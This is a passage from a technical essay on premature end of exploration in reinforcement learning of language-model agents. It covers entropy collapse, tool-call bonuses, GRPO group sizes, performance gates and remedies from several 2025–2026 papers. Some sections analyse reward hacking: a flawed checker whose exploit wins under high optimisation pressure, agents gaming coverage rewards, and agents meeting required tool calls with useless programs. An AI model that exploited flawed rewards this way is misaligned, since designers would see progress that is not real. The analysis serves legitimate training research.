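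$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta A^+ K \left(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\right)$$

where $K$ is the group size, $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct answer and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. In a toy problem with three correct answers, the policy concentrated on the one it had preferred at the start. When all the answers began with equal probability, chance differences in the samples picked an arbitrary winner.

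An update can also raise the total success rate while making an unsampled solution less likely, because probabilities must add up to 1. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group teaches the agent something but misses a rare correct solution. If the agent solves the problem with probability $\mu$, of which the rare solution contributes $\tau$, the chance for a group of $N$ rollouts is

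$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The last two terms remove the groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, since those groups produce no update. For $\mu = 50\%$ and $\tau = 1\%$, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. The usual group sizes are therefore among the most harmful to rare solutions. Very small groups do less damage only because they often produce no update.

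Plyusov and colleagues ran a simulation with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes most correct actions lost probability to a few other correct ones.

Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once a solution's probability is far below $1/K$. That is a fair description of a solution specific to one problem, although its probability never reaches exactly zero. A general habit, such as calling a tool, is harder to lose this way. If the agent calls a tool in one rollout out of 1,000, a batch of 2,048 rollouts on many problems will contain about two such attempts, and what the network learns from them can carry over to other problems. The greater danger for such a habit is that most of the attempts fail.

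### Entropy collapse

Policy entropy is an overall measure of this narrowing. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without trying to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%. Researchers call this rapid fall in entropy "entropy collapse".

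Cui and colleagues derive the cause for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each action. Under one common form of the update, the change in entropy $H$ is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \, \text{Cov}\left(\log \pi(a), A(a)\right)$$

where $A(a)$ is the action's advantage. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the better ones and rises when the better actions are rare. If an agent uses text in 90% of its rollouts and a tool in 10%, reinforcing text lowers its entropy, and reinforcing the tool raises it. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

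Some training practices can speed up the entropy collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO amplifies it by updating several times on the same rollouts. Replaying old successes can also amplify it. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* describes an agent that was trained on a few stored successes from the start, and whose entropy collapsed before it had started using tools often. This is another reason SPEAR increases the weight of self-imitation only gradually.

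Collapse can then stop learning. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes models that began reinforcement learning with low entropy and produced nearly identical rollouts. If all the rollouts fail, the model learns nothing from them. In one run, pass@10 partly recovered between steps 200 and 400 but never returned to its level at step 50.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a simple curve to the relation between entropy and the score $R$ on test problems:

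$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data, but three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, the score would be 33% at an entropy of 1, 49% at 0.1, and 50% at 0, so a run that had reached 0.1 could gain only one more percentage point. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

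The curve describes runs in which nobody intervened to maintain entropy, and Cui and colleagues say that it may not be universal. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its initial level. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where it had levelled off early. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) similarly reports that plain GRPO stopped improving after about 175 steps, when its entropy was nearly gone, while a run with stable entropy continued to improve.

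A model can improve without losing entropy, and losing entropy too fast can limit its improvement, so entropy is a poor proxy for performance. If scores always rose as entropy fell, the rank correlation between entropy and score would be −1. Jin and colleagues found −0.89 on a programming test, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on an instruction-following test.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the fitted curve as a special case of a theoretical model in which training shifts probability between whole solution strategies. The general relation is

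$$b - R \propto e^{H/\kappa}$$

where $b$ is now the success rate of the best strategy and $\kappa$ depends on how many other strategies come close to it. The curve of Cui and colleagues corresponds to $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 2$, halving the distance to the best strategy would use up twice as much entropy. The match is only partial, because $H$ is the entropy over strategies in Liu's model, whereas Cui and colleagues measured the entropy of individual tokens. Liu also shows that entropy rises before it falls if the best strategies start out sufficiently rare, as they might for an agent that is new to a tool.

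### A text method and a tool method

When an agent can get better with practice, ending exploration early does more harm than in a bandit problem, because the abandoned option might have improved. Suppose a mathematics agent can solve problems by reasoning in text, which works 55% of the time, or by using an interpreter, which works only 20% of the time at first but could reach 85% with practice.

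With outcome rewards of 1 and −1, text averages $2 \times 0.55 - 1 = 0.10$ and the tool method averages −0.60. When a group contains both, the tool rollouts have a positive average advantage only if the bonus for using the tool exceeds the difference of 0.70.

Under SPEAR's formula, a rollout with eight calls earns a bonus of $0.8\mu$. With a 200-step decay, this bonus stays above 0.70 until about step 46, when $\mu$ falls to 0.875. If the tool method has improved by then, a smaller bonus is enough. The table shows how successful the method must be for training to keep reinforcing it.

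| Step | Weight $\mu$ | Bonus for eight calls | Tool success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 46 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 49% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 55% |

An agent whose tool method has reached 40% by step 100 is ahead of the schedule. If the method is still at 40% at step 150, the updates have begun to make tool use less likely.

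Now replace the clock with a performance gate at 50%. If the agent uses the tool in 10% of rollouts, its overall success rate at the start is

$$0.9 \times 55\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 51.5\%$$

The agent passes the gate immediately because of its text method. If it uses the tool in half of its rollouts, it passes when the tool method reaches 45%. Even if it uses the tool in 90% of them, it passes at 49%. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two methods' rates, so it always reaches 50% while the tool method is still worse than the text method.

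Once the bonus is gone, the update favours text. The agent then uses the tool less, and the remaining practice may not be enough however long training lasts. If each update reduced the tool's share of rollouts by 5%, all later updates together would contain only as much tool practice as 20 updates at the current share. The decline slows as the tool method catches up, so one that is already at 54% may still overtake text, but one at 45% probably won't.

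Designers cannot detect this from the success rate. If the agent used the tool in half of its rollouts when it passed the gate, its success rate rises from 50% to 55% as it stops using the tool. The designers see an improvement, even though the agent has lost the chance of reaching 85%.

Withdrawing the bonus is reliably safe only once the tool method is the better one, because the outcome reward then reinforces tool use by itself. At 60% against 55%, the tool method earns 0.10 more per rollout from the outcome reward. A gate at 60% would keep the bonus in place until the tool method was better, as long as text stayed at 55%. If practice raised text to 62%, the agent could again pass the gate using text alone, much as a target set too low ended exploration early in the robot experiments with GAGE.

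### Higher averages with less exploration

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Greedy Wins* that training can also teach an agent to stop exploring too soon. They trained language models on bandit problems with five options. A model received the number of tries and average reward for each option, reasoned in text, and chose one. Training episodes lasted 50 choices and test episodes 300, each with new options, so the agents had to learn how to explore rather than which option was best.

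Some agents learned from the rewards, and others learned from a less noisy score based on each option's true average. A third group was rewarded for matching the choices of UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard exploration algorithm. Supervised agents imitated written-out UCB calculations. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models over 64 test episodes. An agent counts as having abandoned the best option if it never chose it from step 150 onwards.

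| Agent or rule | Average reward | Best option chosen | Best option abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on true averages | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Supervised on UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

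Training reduced regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. But every trained agent sometimes gave up on the best option, while the untrained model never did. Average reward does not reveal these failures. For example, the purely greedy rule in the last row abandoned the best option in a quarter of episodes but earned as much on average as the agent trained on rewards.

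The agent that learned to match UCB shows how this can happen. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average and chooses the highest total. For an option tried $N$ times in $t$ steps, the bonus is

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

The agent's written reasoning nearly always used $\log(N+1)$ where UCB uses $\log t$. For an option with two disappointing tries and $C = 0.5$, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 at step 50 to 0.84 at step 300 and keeps growing, so UCB eventually tries the option again. The agent's bonus stays at 0.37 no matter how many steps pass. Late in an episode, UCB mostly picks the option with the highest average, so an agent could earn most of its training reward by doing the same.

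These percentages represent only a few episodes, three for 4.7% and six for 9.4%. The pattern also depends on the model. A 3-billion-parameter model abandoned the best option in 12.5% of episodes before training. Three of its four trained versions did so less often, while the version trained to match UCB did so more often, in 17.2% of episodes. Training can therefore reduce premature commitment in a model already prone to it.

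### How a falling entropy bonus raises optimisation pressure

So far, the reward has been sound and the only danger has been stopping exploration too soon. If the reward is flawed, a long period of exploration can protect the intended objective, because a larger entropy bonus means less optimisation pressure. Karwowski and colleagues define this pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus.

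For a single decision, the best policy under reward $R$ and an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{R(a)/\alpha}$$

Suppose an agent can choose between one real solution worth 1, one exploit worth nothing, and ten other useless actions. A flawed checker gives the exploit a reward of 1.2, while a sound one gives it 0. Both checkers give the ten other actions 0.

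| Bonus weight $\alpha$ | Pressure | Average reward, flawed checker | Real solutions, flawed checker | Real solutions, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 30% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 12% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2% | over 99% |

With the flawed checker, the share of real solutions rises and then falls as the bonus shrinks, while the measured reward climbs throughout. Keeping the bonus at 0.3 would prevent most of that fall, but with the sound checker it would lower the share of real solutions by 28 percentage points.

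The table applies to an agent that already knows the reward for every action. During training, the agent has to discover these rewards, so early decay of its bonus causes trouble under a sound reward. If the agent hasn't yet found the real solution, or can't yet carry it out, it will concentrate on something worse as the bonus falls. Slow decay gives it time to learn. Under a flawed reward, slow decay means the agent takes longer to concentrate on the exploit, but random behaviour also makes it more likely to discover the exploit.

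Designers often do not know which case they are in. The stopping rule for flawed rewards would limit the pressure too, but it would end further learning.

A tool-call reward changes which behaviour earns the most, while an entropy bonus changes how strongly the policy concentrates on that behaviour. Extending the tool-call reward does not protect against a flawed checker, and a large enough reward adds another flaw, as happened with the agent that ran out of room to answer.

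### When stopping early does no harm

Liu proves that switching entirely to one method raises or preserves success on every problem if that method is at least as good as the alternatives on each problem. The abandoned methods may even have been the best for some problems, as in Liu's example of an agent that uses one method 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, then switches entirely to a third.

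| Type of problem | First method | Second method | Mixture | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The switch doesn't hurt performance on any type of problem, even though the first method was best for type A and the second for type B. But Liu proves that if each method is the only one that can solve certain problems, any shift between methods must lower the success rate on some problems, even if it raises the average. A text method and a tool method fall between these two cases. If the tool method learns to solve everything that text can, the agent can safely drop text, but an agent that drops the tool may fail every problem that needs a calculation.

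A fall in entropy may also come mostly from the failures. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the variety among an agent's successful attempts from the variety among its failed ones. If the success rate is $p$, the total entropy is

$$H = H_{\text{outcome}} + p\,H_{\text{successes}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{failures}}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time, split equally between two methods, and fails in eight equally common ways. Its entropy is 2.30. If training raises its success rate to 95% and both methods remain equally common, the entropy drops to 0.96. Entropy has fallen by more than half, but the agent still uses both methods. A designer who restored exploration whenever total entropy fell would make the agent fail more often again.

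On a single problem, a policy can collapse onto one correct solution without changing its success rate. Lochab and colleagues point out that the usual objective gives this policy the same score as one with many correct solutions. But if conditions change and one of four solutions stops working, an agent that divides its attempts equally among the four still succeeds 75% of the time, while an agent that uses only that solution fails every time.

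Low entropy does not always accompany poor results in practice, either. Jin and colleagues found that training on less data lowered entropy, but that a model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on about 17,000.

Stopping early can also be the right choice when little time remains to benefit from what the agent learns. If the agent has only 100 choices between the two options from the start of this section, trying each option ten times gives an expected loss of 7.2, while trying each forty times gives 8.7. With the longer test, the agent identifies the better option more often but has only 20 choices left in which to use it.

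## Ways to avoid ending exploration too early

Designers can change how the agent stores what it learns from exploring, when exploration ends, what counts as exploration, or what reward the agent receives. Each change relies on its own measurable quantity, so each introduces a new proxy.

### Separate values for the task and for exploration

An agent that receives an ordinary exploration bonus learns a single value for each action, which mixes task reward with bonus. Ending the bonus changes later rewards but not the values the agent has already learned. Potential-based bonuses avoid the conflict by cancelling out. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, keep two estimates instead. $Q$ predicts future task reward, $U$ predicts future exploration reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest

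$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\, U(s,a)$$

Setting $\kappa$ to 0 ends exploration at once, without retraining.

In the simplest tests, the exploration reward is 0 for an action the agent has never tried in that state and −1 for a repeat. Suppose a familiar route leads to a task reward of 1 in ten steps, without discounting. With a bonus weight of 0.2, the mixed value of the route is $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$, while an untried action still has a value of 0. An agent acting on these values would avoid the best route it knows. If the two rewards are estimated separately, $Q$ for the route is 1, and the −10 in $U$ has no effect when $\kappa$ is 0.

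Morere and Ramos combined this method with a performance gate in a small taxi game, where the agent earns 1 for delivering a passenger and −0.1 for each wrong pick-up or drop-off. After every training episode, the agent played five test episodes, and exploration stopped if it scored above 0.1 in all five. The agent with separate values met this target after 111 episodes on average, then scored 0.08 per episode. An agent with the same bonus added to its reward needed 242 episodes, then scored −33.26 per episode, the penalty for more than 300 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs.

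The comparison puts the added bonus at a disadvantage. In a related test, Morere and Ramos stopped all learning when they stopped exploration, so the agent could not correct its mixed values. SPEAR's agent, by contrast, keeps learning after its bonus ends. In another test, exploration resumed after a ten-episode pause, and the agents with mixed and separate values then improved at similar rates, so the main benefit of separate values was better behaviour during the pause.

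Designers also cannot determine from separate values when to stop exploration. The average of 0.08 is below the level that all five test episodes had to exceed, so passing the test did not guarantee reliable performance. An agent that delivers the passenger in 70% of episodes has a 17% chance of five successes in a row. If it takes the test after every training episode, it will pass after about six attempts on average, even if it does not improve.

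The method is also difficult to transfer to GRPO, which learns no action values. In GRPO, the bonus changes the language model's own parameters, and designers cannot undo that change by setting a number to zero.

### Minimum levels and repeated checks

A schedule can keep exploration above a fixed minimum instead of reducing it to zero. For an agent that can use text or a tool, designers might require the tool in 5% of rollouts. This guarantees some practice with the tool, but GRPO will still discourage it if those rollouts share groups with more successful text rollouts.

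Reserving whole groups for the tool would solve this problem. Every rollout in such a group uses the tool, and the group's advantages add up to zero, so the update does not discourage calling overall. It still favours working programs over failing ones. If the tool method succeeds 20% of the time and the text method 55%, reserving 5% of groups lowers the measured success rate by only 1.75 percentage points. However, the required call becomes a new proxy, and an agent could meet the requirement with a program that does nothing useful.

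Designers can also require an agent to pass a gate's check several times in a row, which makes the gate harder to pass by luck. Suppose each check on a single task requires at least six successes in eight attempts. An agent that solves the task half the time has a 14% chance of passing one check, but only a 0.3% chance of passing three in a row. An agent that solves it 90% of the time still has an 89% chance of passing all three. Repeated checks delay the end of exploration somewhat but make false passes much rarer.

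More checks don't help if the agent reliably solves the task in text but has not learned a better method that uses a tool. To detect this, the gate would have to compare the two methods on the same tasks, and designers would have to assign the method at random. If the agent chose the method, it might save the tool for difficult problems, which would make the tool look worse than it is.

### Reopening exploration after a stall

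Instead of waiting for performance to fall, a schedule can restore exploration when performance levels off.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, use a schedule for returning to exploration in ARBO, a system in which a language model writes reward functions for robots, power grids and traffic signals. Testing each reward function requires training a new policy with it. The language model spends its first five rounds on new designs, then refines the best one so far. After 20 rounds without a new best score, it returns to new designs for five rounds, stopping early if one of them sets a new best.

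To test the schedule, Li and colleagues ran one version that always refined and another that always started afresh. On a traffic task, both versions matched the full system. On the power grid, where useful feedback is rare, the version that always refined lost most of the gain. That version lacked both the five opening rounds of exploration and the later returns to it, so the experiment does not show how much those later returns contributed.

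Exploration may rarely have reopened, because the search could not return to fresh designs before round 26. The budget was 128 reward functions for most tasks and 72 for robot walking, and the language model set the number proposed per round. At four per round, the budget would allow 32 rounds for most tasks but only 18 for robot walking, too few for exploration to reopen.

A rule that resumes exploration after 20 scores without a new record uses the record score as a proxy for progress, so a lucky score can restart the count even when the search has stalled. If a run has stopped improving and its scores vary only by chance, the probability that the next 20 scores include a new record is $20/(n+20)$, where $n$ is the number of scores so far. After 20 scores, that is 50%. Requiring a minimum improvement would prevent tiny gains from restarting the count, but it could also make slow progress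 look like a stall.

ARBO searches over reward functions and stores every earlier design, so it can return to an abandoned one without losing anything. A policy that has stopped using a tool, however, may have lost some of its skill with it. Suppose an agent has levelled off at 55% success with text, while its tool method succeeds 45% of the time. With outcome rewards of 1 and −1, the tool method earns 0.20 less per rollout on average. Restoring SPEAR's bonus at half weight would add 0.40 for eight calls, enough to favour tool use again. But if the tool method improves by one percentage point every five steps, it needs 50 steps to catch up. If the bonus lasted only five steps, the tool method would still be behind when it ended, and training would discourage it again.

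### Encouraging uncertainty after tool results

A different repair changes which parts of a rollout receive extra weight. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, focus on the text an agent writes after its program returns a result, where it has to decide what the result means. Their method, TAO-RL, adjusts the advantage $A$ of each token:

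$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,(1 + 0.01\, g_t\, h_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is 1 for the most uncertain 20% of tokens after tool results and 0 for all others. The number $h_t$ is how many standard deviations the token's entropy is above average.

The adjustment is small. For a token two standard deviations above average, it changes an advantage of 1.73 to 1.76 and one of −0.58 to −0.59. It also strengthens the penalty for uncertain tokens in failed rollouts. The agent therefore gets no reward for being uncertain or making more calls, unlike an agent with an entropy bonus or a tool-call reward.

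TAO-RL also filters the training data. It removes wrong rollouts in which every program crashed, and groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. In the opening example of four rollouts, the filter would remove the one whose program crashed, so the crash would no longer count against coding. The rollout whose program printed nothing would stay, because that program ran without an error.

The table gives averages over six mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per problem.

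| Training | Success rate | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a code interpreter | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| With the filter | 41.6% | 66.7% |
| With the entropy adjustment and a simpler filter | 44.5% | 68.5% |
| Full TAO-RL | 45.4% | 71.6% |

Plain training raised the success rate but reduced coverage. The filter alone produced about 85% of the full method's gain over plain training. The rest is harder to attribute, because Cao and colleagues did not test the entropy adjustment without filtering. Changing a few advantages by 2% probably made little difference, although a setting ten times as strong clearly reduced performance.

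On AIME 2024, TAO-RL made 2.3 calls per problem and scored 35.4%. AEPO, another method that uses entropy to direct exploration, made 3.6 calls and scored 16.7%. This is further evidence against using the number of calls to decide when an agent has explored enough.

TAO-RL's new proxy is entropy after a tool result. This entropy can be high because the agent faces a real choice or because the tool returned garbled output, like the noisy television. TAO-RL also discards groups in which every answer is wrong, so it would not help a beginner that never succeeds with a tool.

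### Exploration as a separate objective

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) train the agent to explore in rollouts separate from those used for tasks. In a task rollout, the agent earns a reward for completing the task. In an exploration rollout, it gets no task and is told to find out how the environment works. Its reward is checkpoint coverage, the share of places, objects and possible actions on a hidden list that it discovers. GRPO compares exploration rollouts only with each other, so it never ranks coverage against task success.

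The instruction plays a similar role to $\kappa$ in the method of Morere and Ramos. Designers can switch exploration off by giving the agent a task, without having to train away habits it learned from an exploration bonus. But the same network still learns both to explore and to do tasks, so each behaviour can affect the other.

Training on tasks alone made agents worse at exploring. In three text environments, the average coverage of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 28.5% to 18.8%. Part of this fall may come from agents that stop as soon as they see no task. In one bedroom, for example, the agent trained on tasks alone stopped after one step, while the agent trained on both tasks and exploration took 49 steps and covered 87% of the checkpoints.

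Ye and colleagues varied the ratio of task rollouts to exploration rollouts in ALFWorld, the simulated household, to find the best mixture for a fixed training budget. They tested each agent with and without first letting it explore the environment and write itself a summary.

| Task to exploration rollouts | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |
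| 10:1 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| 5:1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 3:1 | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| 1:3 | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| 1:5 | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| 1:10 | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |

At the best ratio, the agent trained on both exploration and tasks practised tasks in a sixth fewer rollouts than the agent trained on tasks alone. Even without exploring first, it did better by 5.9 percentage points, well above the reported variation of about one point. This may be partly because it learned to recover from mistakes. Among failed attempts, the share of repeated actions was 25%, compared with 63% for the agent trained on tasks alone.

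Coverage can still rise without useful learning. A program checks coverage by matching text in the environment's replies. The agent gets credit for a place when it receives the place's description, for an object when the object appears after an interaction, and for an action when the action works. An agent could therefore raise its coverage by memorising one routine, such as opening every cupboard and moving whatever is inside, and repeating it everywhere. The reward does not depend on whether the agent remembers anything or writes an accurate summary. It may also favour many easy discoveries over one difficult discovery that matters for the task.

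A more demanding measure is whether the summary helps another agent. Ye and colleagues gave summaries from several models to the same 4-billion-parameter agent. Summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which had an average coverage of 89.5%, raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B covered only 30.9%, and its summaries lowered the success rate by 1.7 points. High coverage accompanied useful knowledge in these tests, but none of the models had been trained on coverage. Such training creates pressure to raise coverage without gaining useful knowledge.

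Designers could reward the explorer for improving the second agent's success, although this would require many more rollouts. They would also need to vary the environments, or the explorer could memorise advice for familiar rooms.

The checkpoints come from the environment's internal records, which designers have for a simulated house but not for most real websites or companies. The checkpoints also measure exploration within one environment. An agent can discover every object in a room without trying a different method of solving its tasks.

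### Rewarding only the outcome

Designers can reward only task completion, so that there is no bonus to withdraw later. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and use tools to look up or change records in a database. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, with nothing added for correct formatting or successful tool calls. They argue that more complicated rewards can discourage trial and error, and that leaving out a reward for tool syntax prevents agents from exploiting it.

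Before reinforcement learning, the agents trained on about 2,000 example conversations. The table shows what each stage added for a 32-billion-parameter model. The first three columns are customer-service tests from TAU2-Bench, and the last is a general test of multi-turn tool use.

| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | General tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
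| Examples only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 28.4% |

Reinforcement learning without examples helped in all three customer-service tests but not in the general test. The experiment supports using both stages, but it does not show that an outcome reward is better than a reward with a tool bonus, because Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparable agent with the bonus.

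The result also seems to conflict with SPEAR, whose agent stopped writing code under an outcome reward. A likely explanation is that SPEAR's mathematics agent could work in text instead, while a customer-service agent cannot change an order without calling a tool. An outcome reward is therefore safer when the agent cannot fall back on a worse solution that avoids the tool.

Even here, the outcome is a proxy. The original benchmark also required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items were in stock. Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement because it made correct tool use harder to learn. An agent could therefore change the right record, leave the customer's question unanswered and still get full reward.

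### Choosing questions that need the tool

The choice of training questions can partly replace a bonus. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using tools that read text, extract data from charts and locate objects. The model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Answers the checker could not read counted as wrong, so the reward needed no separate format term.

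To choose the questions, they stopped the model partway through its reasoning, then had it continue four times with a tool's result and four times without it. If the result raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they classed the question as repairable. If it lowered the rate by that much and no other tool helped, they classed the question as harmful. They divided the remaining questions into those the model always solved, those it almost never solved, and those where success depended mainly on its reasoning.

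Four attempts are few for such a decision. If the model solves a question half the time with or without the tool, chance alone will produce a gap of 50 percentage points or more in 29% of comparisons. But in a check with no tool results, Cui and colleagues found false labels in only 2.3% of cases, probably because the model solved most questions either almost always or almost never.

During training, the method updates the mixture of questions every 100 steps. It takes recent rollouts with a tool call and continues them from just before the call with tools disabled. For rollouts without a call, it adds one before the answer. It then draws more questions from categories where calls help, where they would have helped, or where they do harm. Suppose the agent calls a tool in 20% of rollouts in one category. If these calls raise success by 10 points, and calls in the other rollouts would have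 raised it by 30, the category's score is

$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.26$$

Nearly all of the score comes from missed opportunities. The success rate cannot measure these because it contains no information about how the agent would have done with the tool.

The method also sets minimum shares for the four categories of questions it trains on. For example, repairable questions always make up at least 40% of the mixture, and questions the model almost never solves make up at least 5%. The table shows average accuracy on held-out tests.

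| Training | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Chosen mixture, never updated | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Updated every 400 steps | 81.3% | 45.9% |
| Updated every 100 steps | 82.6% | 46.6% |
| Updated every 10 steps | 80.2% | 45.4% |

About half of the improvement in perception came from the initial choice of questions and half from updating the mixture. Updating very frequently worked less well because the estimates were noisy. It also added 36% overhead to rollout generation, compared with less than 4% for updating every 100 steps.

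Cui and colleagues trained agents only on outcomes, with no reward for tool calls, but the mixture of questions still created an incentive to call tools too often or too rarely. When training started with four times the usual weight on repairable questions, the agent called a tool on 98% of test questions, compared with only 7% when harmful questions had the extra weight.

The label that marks a question as repairable is a new proxy, and it depends on how well the model can currently use a tool. A model may gain nothing from a tool until it has practiced with it, so the method could classify questions that would be useful for training as hopeless. To check for this, Cui and colleagues gave a copy of the model some training in using tool results, and 94% of the labels stayed the same. However, reading text from an image takes little practice. Writing programs takes more, so the mathematics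 agent's early failures would probably have hidden much of the interpreter's value.

### A test for a premature stop

None of these repairs proves that a particular gate ended exploration at the right time, but designers could test this by training copies of the agent with and without further exploration. The experiment below is a proposal, and its results are hypothetical.

Suppose a performance gate is triggered at step 100. The designers save the policy, the state of the training algorithm and the position in the training data, then make ten copies. Five copies lose the bonus immediately and train for 300 steps on the outcome reward. The other five keep the bonus for 100 steps, then train without it for 200. Each copy uses a different random seed.

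The designers should compare the copies at the end, when every copy has gone at least 200 steps without a bonus. An earlier comparison would be misleading, because the bonus can lower the success rate while it lasts. They should test all copies on the same held-out problems at the same sampling temperature, and record pass@k and cost as well as the success rate. Each pair in the table gives the figure for the copies that lost the bonus at once, followed by the figure for those that kept it longer.

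| Success rate | pass@16 | Calls per problem | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 72% | 70% / 88% | 1 / 5 | The gate fired too early |
| 55% / 55% | 70% / 70% | 1 / 1 | No sign of a premature stop |
| 55% / 56% | 70% / 82% | 1 / 3 | New solutions, but not yet reliable |
| 55% / 51% | 70% / 69% | 1 / 7 | The bonus left a harmful habit |

If only pass@16 improves, the designers should continue training both sets of copies without the bonus to see whether the outcome reward makes the new solutions reliable or eliminates them. Before accepting any improvement, they should also check a sample of the successful rollouts for exploits.

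Smaller differences take more copies to detect. If final success rates vary between copies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, five copies on each side can reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, while three on each side can detect only a difference of about 4.5 points or more. The designers should report every copy's result separately, because some copies may learn a tool well while others don't learn it at all. If two copies reach 85% and three stay at 55%, the 67% average describes none of them and obscures the useful finding that longer exploration sometimes works.

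The gate may have been wrong even if the copies show no difference. A further 100 steps may have been too few, or the agent may already have been using the tool too rarely when the gate fired. The designers could add copies that keep the bonus for longer or practise the tool in reserved groups. They should also compare copies at equal computing time, because rollouts with many tool calls are longer, so the copies without the bonus could run more steps in the same time.

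Training ten copies for 300 steps each takes about as much compute as seven or eight complete runs of 400 steps. Few designers would use that much every time a gate fires. They could run the test once on a smaller model before adopting a gate, then repeat it with a few copies of the full-sized model. The repeat is useful because a larger model may start with better text reasoning and reach the same gate with less practice at using the tool.
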